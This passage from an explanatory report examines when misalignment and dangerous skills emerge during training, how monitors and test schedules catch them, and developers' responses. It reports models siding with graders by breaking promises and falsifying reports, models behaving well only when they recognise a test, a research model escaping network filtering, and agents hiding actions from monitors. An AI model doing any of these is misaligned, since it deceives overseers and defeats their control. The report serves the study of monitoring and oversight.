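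Each run lasted about 40 training steps, with around eight checkpoints. In one DeepSeek run, the difference stayed near zero until step 8, then grew sharply to about three points by the end. The model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8. The average across the seven runs that ended in misalignment was also 93%, so a developer could often have stopped early and kept most of the intended skill.

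Schreiber and Goldstein describe the misalignment as emerging late in training. It is late relative to the coding task, but step 8 is only a fifth of the way through the run. The timing also varied with the seed. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

"Safe" here means that the difference from the secure copy wasn't statistically significant. A tendency that grew steadily from the first step would count as safe until it was large enough to detect in 720 answers. The DeepSeek curve looks abrupt, but the other dates are weaker evidence that nothing happened earlier.

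Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, who tried to break the overall change in behaviour into parts. Alignment made up only about 3% of the change and worsened last, after the model's style and persona had shifted. A change in style might therefore give early warning, but it would cause many false alarms because most fine-tuning changes a model's style.

The training data affects the timing too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task. No checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task was still aligned. The medical advice probably had this effect because it closely resembles the content of the test, which includes questions about harm and people's safety.

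Different harmful tendencies can also appear at different times in the same training run. When trained on insecure code, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 became less truthful by step 3, but its general misalignment score remained safe until step 36. Both measures got worse in only five of the 15 cases where at least one did. A monitor who relied on a single test would have missed many of the cases where behaviour worsened.

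OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model's tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its starting level slightly before its broader misalignment did, which gave a small behavioural warning. In the same paper, misalignment appeared in far fewer steps with ordinary fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, so a lead time measured with one method may not hold for the other.

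### Does the network change before its behaviour?

If a model's internal activity changed before its answers did, a monitor could act before the model misbehaved. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they measured the original model's average internal activity under instructions that expressed the trait and under instructions that contradicted it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction, d.

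During fine-tuning they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and calculated

drift = (h_k − h₀) · d

where h_k is the average internal activity at checkpoint k and h₀ is the average before fine-tuning. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs converted the seven drift values into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%.

On 36 new runs with 13 checkpoints each, the monitor missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. But it gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead time was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test. The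 checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the internal change may have come a few steps earlier than the behaviour without being detected.

All five flagged safe checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early warnings more than false alarms. None of the runs that stayed below the line raised an alarm, but there were only 12 of them, and all used the same dataset of number sequences. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

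A large internal change doesn't necessarily mean a model will behave badly. In a separate experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or sensible advice about extreme sports. For Meta's LLaMA model, the sensible advice caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous advice, yet the models trained on it gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time. The monitor had to use the pattern across all seven traits to tell the two kinds of training apart.

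Whether the internal change looked gradual depended on the training method. Most of the runs trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. In these runs, the drift built up over about 60 steps. When the researchers trained all the weights, the drift levelled off within ten steps, by the first checkpoint after the start. A monitor calibrated on the slower runs missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints in these faster ones.

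*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives more reason for scepticism. Its experiments took models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment while tracking the direction of the adapter's weights and the strength of the training signal. Both measures sometimes shifted, but neither consistently predicted when behaviour would change. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nghiem and colleagues, because the choice of internal measure seems to matter a great deal. They found that the overall size of an adapter's weights was also a poor guide and missed half of the dangerous checkpoints.

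The same experiments are a reason to distrust sudden changes in behaviour. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers standardised the data without changing its meaning, they could make the models misaligned repeatedly. *An Emergent Mirage* concludes that some of the reported effect may come from superficial features of the data and the tests.

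According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning can help predict how well aligned its answers to them will be afterwards. That could help a monitor choose questions, but it doesn't show at which training step the answers will get worse.

### Siding with the grader

Developers can usually avoid training a model on reckless medical advice, but in reinforcement learning they can't so easily avoid an automatic grader that rewards something slightly different from what they want. A model can then learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests often can't detect it, because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what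 the developer wants.

To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other, they swapped the preferences. Both copies then wrote programs. If R₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that mainly use double quotes and R₂ is the share for the second, the measure is

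gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The formula compares log-odds because a difference in percentages can't grow much when a share is already close to 0% or 100%.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding habits and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose between the first and last checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. It changed much less in the other pairings, which suggests that later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase was nearly steady on two of the four main tests. It was smaller on the other two, where the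 change for some pairings was uncertain or slightly negative.

A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
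|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result. The difference between the columns matters here, and it grew a lot, but the experiment used only two checkpoints, so the growth could have been steady or sudden. The percentages themselves aren't the model's ordinary rates of dishonesty, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

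It is also unclear whether the result generalizes. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce reward-seeking, or the method may work less well on Olmo. However, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5, which is evidence of a similar trend at another company.

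### Why a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Because reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded answers more likely, any trait that those answers tend to share will spread, even if the grader pays no attention to it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, a simple version is

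change in q per step ≈ s × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share of answers with the trait. The strength of selection, s, depends on how much more reward those answers get on average and on how far each update moves the model. Suppose s stays at 0.01 and one answer in 1,000 has the trait at the start.

| Training step | Share of answers with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 2% |
| 600 | 29% |
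| 900 | 89% |
| 1,200 | 99.4% |

The pressure on the model is constant, but a monitor who reads 100 answers at each of these checkpoints would probably see no cases, then two, then a jump. The rise is linear in log-odds, so a monitor who could measure the trait while it was still rare might be able to forecast the increase. Reading 10,000 answers at the start would turn up about ten cases.

In real training, s changes as the model improves and the tasks vary. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely followed the actual changes in language models. However, it is easier to explain a trait's spread from the rewards at the time than to predict it hundreds of steps ahead.

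Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test competing explanations of why a model became misaligned and developers can address the cause. Monitors might be able to measure the pressure towards a bad trait while the trait itself is still too rare to cause concern. Nobody has yet shown that this gives useful warning in a large training run.

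*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reward-seeking should win out over habits that earn reward without considering the grader. Training reinforces a habit that suits one kind of task only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. In this model, more varied training therefore favours reward-seeking, and enough variety lets it dominate even if it was very rare at first. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when both initial rarity and task variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. If real training works similarly, a developer could cross that boundary just by adding new kinds of tasks, and a trend from the previous, narrower run would not predict the change.

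### When a flat score hides growth

A test can also miss a tendency because its prompts don't bring it out. Schreiber and Goldstein found an example by giving hostile prompts to models whose training they had stopped early. Under these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse by about as much as its copy trained on secure code, so stopping early seems to have worked. But Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. Much of the harmful tendency was already present at that checkpoint, although the model's ordinary test score had shown no significant problem.

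This elicitation problem also affects capability tests, and it can create a false jump. If a monitor uses mild prompts for most of a run and harsher ones near the end, the score may jump even though the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, the monitor can also run the harsher prompts on earlier checkpoints.

A harder problem arises when the model recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed the test and chose the answer they expected the evaluators to want. Recognition can increase during training, so a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test could become better at recognising tests while its underlying harmful tendency grows.

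| Checkpoint | Bad behaviour when the model doesn't recognise a test | Tests it recognises | Bad behaviour the monitor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 87.5% | 5% |

The tendency has grown eightfold while the test score has stayed the same. Real numbers wouldn't cancel exactly, but even partial recognition would make the curve too flat. Extrapolating from that smooth curve would make the monitor more confident in the wrong answer.

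Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs through fine-tuning, which partly addresses this problem because the test prompt no longer has to mention what the grader wants. Measuring internal activity may also help, but Nghiem and colleagues didn't test their monitor on models that recognise evaluations and make no claims about how it would perform on them.

### What so few checkpoints can show

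| Study | Checkpoints compared | How the change looked |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code | About 8 per run | Abrupt in one DeepSeek run, with the onset varying between models and seeds |
| Nghiem and colleagues, internal drift | 13 per run | Gradual with adapters, very fast when all the weights were trained |
| Højmark and colleagues, coding habits | 4 | Upward but uneven |
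| Højmark and colleagues, honesty | 2 | A large increase of unknown shape |
| vigji, Olmo 3 | Before and after reinforcement learning | No increase found |

With eight checkpoints, a tendency that developed over an eighth of the run could look the same as one that appeared in a single step. The evidence for a sudden change is therefore strongest for DeepSeek, but it comes from a run of about 40 steps on data that the researchers chose because it was harmful. Reward-seeking is the most worrying of these tendencies in a commercial model. There is good evidence that it grew in o3, but hardly any about how quickly.

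Better evidence wouldn't take much work to gather. A 40-step run is short enough for researchers to save and test the model at every step. For the honesty experiment, each extra o3 checkpoint would need only two more fine-tuned copies, whereas Højmark and colleagues trained 36 per checkpoint to study coding habits. By training 20 more copies, OpenAI could test ten more checkpoints and find out whether the gap widened steadily or all at once.

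## How often are models tested during training, and is it often enough?

Leading developers test their models during training, but their published rules allow gaps between tests long enough for an abrupt gain to start and finish undetected. The early rules set these gaps by the amount of compute used in training. Anthropic has since scheduled its public risk reports by calendar time, and OpenAI now monitors some training runs almost continuously for bad behaviour, which isn't the same as testing what a model could do.

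### What the written rules require

Company policies typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ on how much a model may change between tests.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so it rises fourfold if a developer doubles both the compute it uses and the efficiency of its training method. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which take little extra compute.

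OpenAI's first framework, published as a draft in December 2023, placed tests closer together. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes testing at least once per doubling of effective compute, using a copy of the model fine-tuned by testers for dangerous skills. The summary also expresses hope that OpenAI would lower its danger thresholds in the final version. The thresholds matter as much as the spacing, because frequent tests achieve little if only an extreme result leads to action.

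Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. To allow for the long gaps between tests, the company planned to set warning thresholds low enough that a model would reach them well before becoming dangerous.

Later rules give developers more discretion. Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are asked to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points and can define them by time, training compute or stage of development. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has deployed to the public and, in some cases, inside the company. These assessments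 may therefore not cover a checkpoint from an unfinished training run.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of danger. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. It can do this only if it notices the dangerous capability while still developing the model. To do so, it relies partly on automated tests, which it can run often, and reserves slower expert studies for cases that need them.

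The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it releases publicly that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

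The deadlines for these reports depend on dates and deployment, not on compute. Anthropic can test more often than it publishes, and says it will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But the rules for the reports don't specify how many checkpoints of the next model it will test, or when.

### Why the unit matters

When tests are scheduled at fixed time intervals, faster progress means models can change more between tests. In an example from Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

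| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 7.6 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold a year | 3.8 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

A six-month interval is stricter than Anthropic's original fourfold rule at the slower rate, but allows more than twice as much growth as that rule at the faster rate. Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a danger threshold itself if automated research plausibly caused it. The calendar rule would therefore be weakest in the situation that the policy is most concerned about. The extra triggers for riskier models make up for some of this, but they apply only after somebody notices that a model is riskier.

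The table compares successive models. The compute rules look worse within one training run, because compute grows much faster there. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and ends with ten times the effective compute of the last model tested. A fourfold rule requires a test on day 40. The next test would be due at sixteen times the old model's compute, which the run never reaches, so the last 60 days require no further test. If the run ends at only three times the old model's compute, the rule requires no test during the run. A three-month rule adds about one test.

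The rules set minimums, and a sensible developer also tests the finished model before release. But that test can't give any warning during training. If the model has gained a dangerous skill, the developer has had a copy of the dangerous weights ever since the skill appeared.

### The chance that a test falls at the right time

How likely is a test to catch a change in progress? Suppose tests come at every k-fold rise in compute, and the change lasts while compute grows by a factor of g. Suppose also that the change is equally likely to begin anywhere on a logarithmic scale, so that the stretch from day 10 to day 20 counts as much as the stretch from day 40 to day 80. The chance that at least one test falls during the change is then

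ln g / ln k

or 100% if g is at least as large as k.

| Growth in compute during the change | Tests at every twofold rise | Tests at every fourfold rise | Tests at every sixfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19-fold | 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 2-fold | 100% | 50% | 39% |
| 5-fold | 100% | 100% | 90% |

In Olsson and colleagues' models, the induction-head transition happened while training tokens, and so compute, roughly doubled. If models were tested at every fourfold rise in compute, half of all changes that take one doubling would start and finish between two tests.

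*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 draft, used the same research to argue for more frequent tests. It said the change happened over a fivefold rise in compute, and argued that some other gain might alter a model's risks over a threefold rise or less. Anthropic's spacing would then be "potentially unsafe" and OpenAI's wiser, if OpenAI could keep to it. Anthropic's tests would always have caught a fivefold change partway through, so the argument depends on faster gains being possible. The token counts suggest that they are, because the change in the commentary's own example took only a doubling.

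The 1.19-fold row describes the warning window before the gain, not the gain itself. In Howe's experiments, copying skill typically arrived at 1.19 times the training step at which its precursor set off an alarm. A monitor who tests for the precursor at every fourfold increase in training steps would have a one-in-eight chance of testing inside that window. Testing at every doubling would raise the chance to only one in four.

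Howe's figure comes from very small models, so the window in a large one could be wider or narrower. The result also depends on when the skill is assumed to arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive on any day of the run, more weight falls on late arrivals, and the tests are furthest apart in days late in the run. With tests on days 25 and 100, the monitor would be in time only for a skill that arrived between day 25 and about day 30, which is a 6% chance for a skill that arrives between the two tests.

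A monitor has to test at every 1.19-fold rise to be certain that a test falls within a 1.19-fold window. That takes 14 tests from day 10 to the end of a 100-day run, about two days apart at first and 15 days apart by the end. Fourteen automated tests of one precursor are feasible, but 14 full assessments by biologists and security experts probably aren't.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI provides the best public evidence of how a developer responds to a dangerous gain. In July 2026, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early August, an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra performed unexpectedly well in internal cybersecurity tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

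OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened the isolated environments in which the models train. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold because OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first, to see how the models behaved and check that the safeguards worked.

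Before its two-week training pause, OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had made work on the new safeguards more urgent but had not directly prompted them.

The August post also said that OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Previously, it had focused on its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and on models in use inside the company, leaving out some other runs in which models used tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.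 After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This system faced a real incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again and decided to start a fresh run rather than continue training the model involved.

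A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to 卜's Chinese news summary of the proposals, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member has to write a report looking for flaws in the safety argument. Senior leaders then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

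OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported later that month. It had first set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The article doesn't mention whether the largest planned run had begun. It also describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

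An attack, a set of strong test results and an escape prompted these pauses. No pause came from extrapolating a capability curve or spotting a precursor inside a network. This is some evidence that developers act on a danger when it is already visible, though OpenAI may also have internal forecasts it doesn't publish.

### From a warning to a decision

Even when tests are frequent enough, the warning must come early enough for people to act. Suppose a precursor crosses its alarm level on day 50 of a 100-day run. If Howe's ratio held, the skill would appear 9.5 days later, on about day 59, with a likely range of 5.5 to 18 days after the alarm.

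The developer doesn't get all of that time. If it tests at every 1.19-fold rise, the test will on average come about halfway through the window, leaving roughly five days. Daily tests would leave nearly all of the nine and a half days. The developer then has to confirm the result. The tests of Astra that led to OpenAI's first announcement ran over "the past few days", and the company reached its conclusion the night before publication. If confirmation takes three days, about two days remain with the sparser tests and about six with daily ones.

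A firmer conclusion took much longer. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer who waited 25 days after the alarm on day 50 would have had a model with the skill for more than two weeks before reaching a conclusion.

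Safeguards also take time to build. Eleven days after OpenAI first raised the possibility of Critical capabilities, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

The comparison with Astra isn't exact. OpenAI was judging a skill the model might already have, and it hasn't said when in training it ran the tests. Deciding whether an internal component has formed might be quicker than deciding how well a model can attack real systems. But it could also take longer, because staff would have to explain to senior managers why they should stop an expensive run over a skill nobody has seen.

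OpenAI's experience supports acting on a provisional result. Pausing the run stops the skill from developing while experts argue, and the developer can restart from the same checkpoint if the alarm was false. A two-day pause in a 100-day run is a much smaller loss than a month of uncertainty with a model that is still learning.

For a skill that builds up over several days, how fast the machines stop matters less, because the slow parts are testing and deciding. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, 2026) says OpenAI reported in November that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is a great improvement on two and a half hours if the model is attacking somebody's computers, but two and a half hours is only about 0.1% of a 100-day run.

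### Quick tests and thorough ones

Anthropic has lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Its public log of policy changes includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the company said the delay had produced better evaluations by letting its teams draw out more of the model's abilities. It also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

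Testing more thoroughly but less often was reasonable if gains are gradual, because a rushed test can miss a skill that is already there, while a delay matters little. The case for frequent testing is stronger if gains are abrupt. Suppose a thorough assessment recognises a precursor 95% of the time, but the developer can run it only at every fourfold rise in compute. Suppose also that a quick automated test recognises the precursor 60% of the time, and the developer can run it at every 1.19-fold rise.

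| Schedule | Chance of testing in the 1.19-fold window | Chance of recognising the precursor | Chance of a timely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test at every fourfold rise | 12.5% | 95% | 12% |
| Quick test at every 1.19-fold rise | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The quick test is five times as likely to give a timely warning, but repeating it doesn't necessarily make up for its weaknesses. If it misses a skill because its prompts are bad, it will probably miss that skill every time, and more negative results will add no reassurance. Thorough tests also do better on skills that persist, because they find them eventually, though maybe late, whereas a poor automated test could miss them right up to release.

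Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days, if the errors are independent. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a few days of expert testing on a saved checkpoint while training continues, but less so if each alarm stops the run. However, if training continues during a five-day test of the day-50 checkpoint, the model will have trained for 10% longer by the time the results arrive.

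The obvious solution is to use quick tests to decide when to run thorough ones. OpenAI's monitoring works this way, running simple detectors all the time and more compute-intensive investigators only when needed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, which gives some idea of how much nearly continuous observation requires.

However, that system monitors what models do. A model can gain the ability to design a dangerous virus during training, but if it is never asked to design one, its actions will contain no sign of that ability. Skills like this still need their own tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as separate methods and discusses the limits of each, including models that recognise a test.

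If a thorough assessment finds a new skill, testers can also search the run's saved checkpoints for the point where it appeared, as Baherwani and colleagues did. This gives no warning about the current run, but it would help the developer decide how often to test during the next one.

Containment reduces the harm from a gain that everyone misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts isolated environments first among the safeguards for the research stage and places alignment tests under internal deployment. If a model has no route to the internet, a few days' delay in discovering a hacking skill is tolerable. The escape in September showed that isolation can fail, and a sudden gain in hacking is the kind of change most likely to break it. Isolation also doesn't help if somebody steals the weights.

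### Safety margins

The other way to cope with gaps between tests is to set the alarm early. A safety margin is the amount of further training between the level that sets off the alarm and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy set it at a sixfold rise in effective compute. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test, and the developer finds out only at the next one, when compute has risen fourfold. Compute can then rise another 1.5-fold before the model reaches the dangerous level, so if the late test comes on day 40, the developer has until day 60.

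The margin has to cover both the gap between tests and the time people need to respond. Suppose a test on day 50 sets off the alarm and the developer needs three weeks to prepare. The model must then not become dangerous until after day 71, which is 1.42 times as far into the run as day 50. Multiplying 1.42 by the spacing between tests, also expressed as a ratio, gives the smallest safe margin.

| Tests at every | Previous test | Smallest safe margin |
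|---|---|---|
| Sixfold rise | Day 8 | 8.5-fold |
| Fourfold rise | Day 12 or 13 | 5.7-fold |
| Twofold rise | Day 25 | 2.8-fold |
| 1.19-fold rise | Day 42 | 1.7-fold |
| Continuous testing | Day 50 | 1.4-fold |

Anthropic's original fourfold tests with a sixfold margin would just have been enough in this example, but not earlier in a run. If the alarm came on day 20, three weeks would be longer than the whole run so far, so fourfold tests would need an 8.2-fold margin.

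Testing more often allows a much smaller margin, but even with continuous testing, the margin must cover the 1.42-fold rise that happens while people respond. Howe's precursor gave a margin of only 1.19-fold. More tests wouldn't help a developer in that position, who has to respond faster or pause the run.

A more basic problem is that margins are hard to measure. To know that a model is a sixfold rise away from danger, testers need an easier task and a curve relating its difficulty to that of the dangerous one. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative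 predictions in future.

The margin was safe only if gains stayed gradual, and Anthropic had no measurement that would have shown in advance that gains were about to become abrupt. If a skill appears abruptly, testers have nothing to measure at a sixth of the compute. Testing easier versions of the task helps if the model learns those first. Testing for a known precursor also helps, but then the margin can't be wider than the gap between the precursor and the skill.

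Gradual gains can also use up a margin faster than planned. A margin measured in compute lasts fewer days when a developer adds computing power more quickly, and one measured in loss would have lasted fewer days once OpenAI's trend steepened in 2026. Developers therefore need to recalculate how many days the margin lasts whenever the pace of training changes, and test more often if that is less time than they need to respond.
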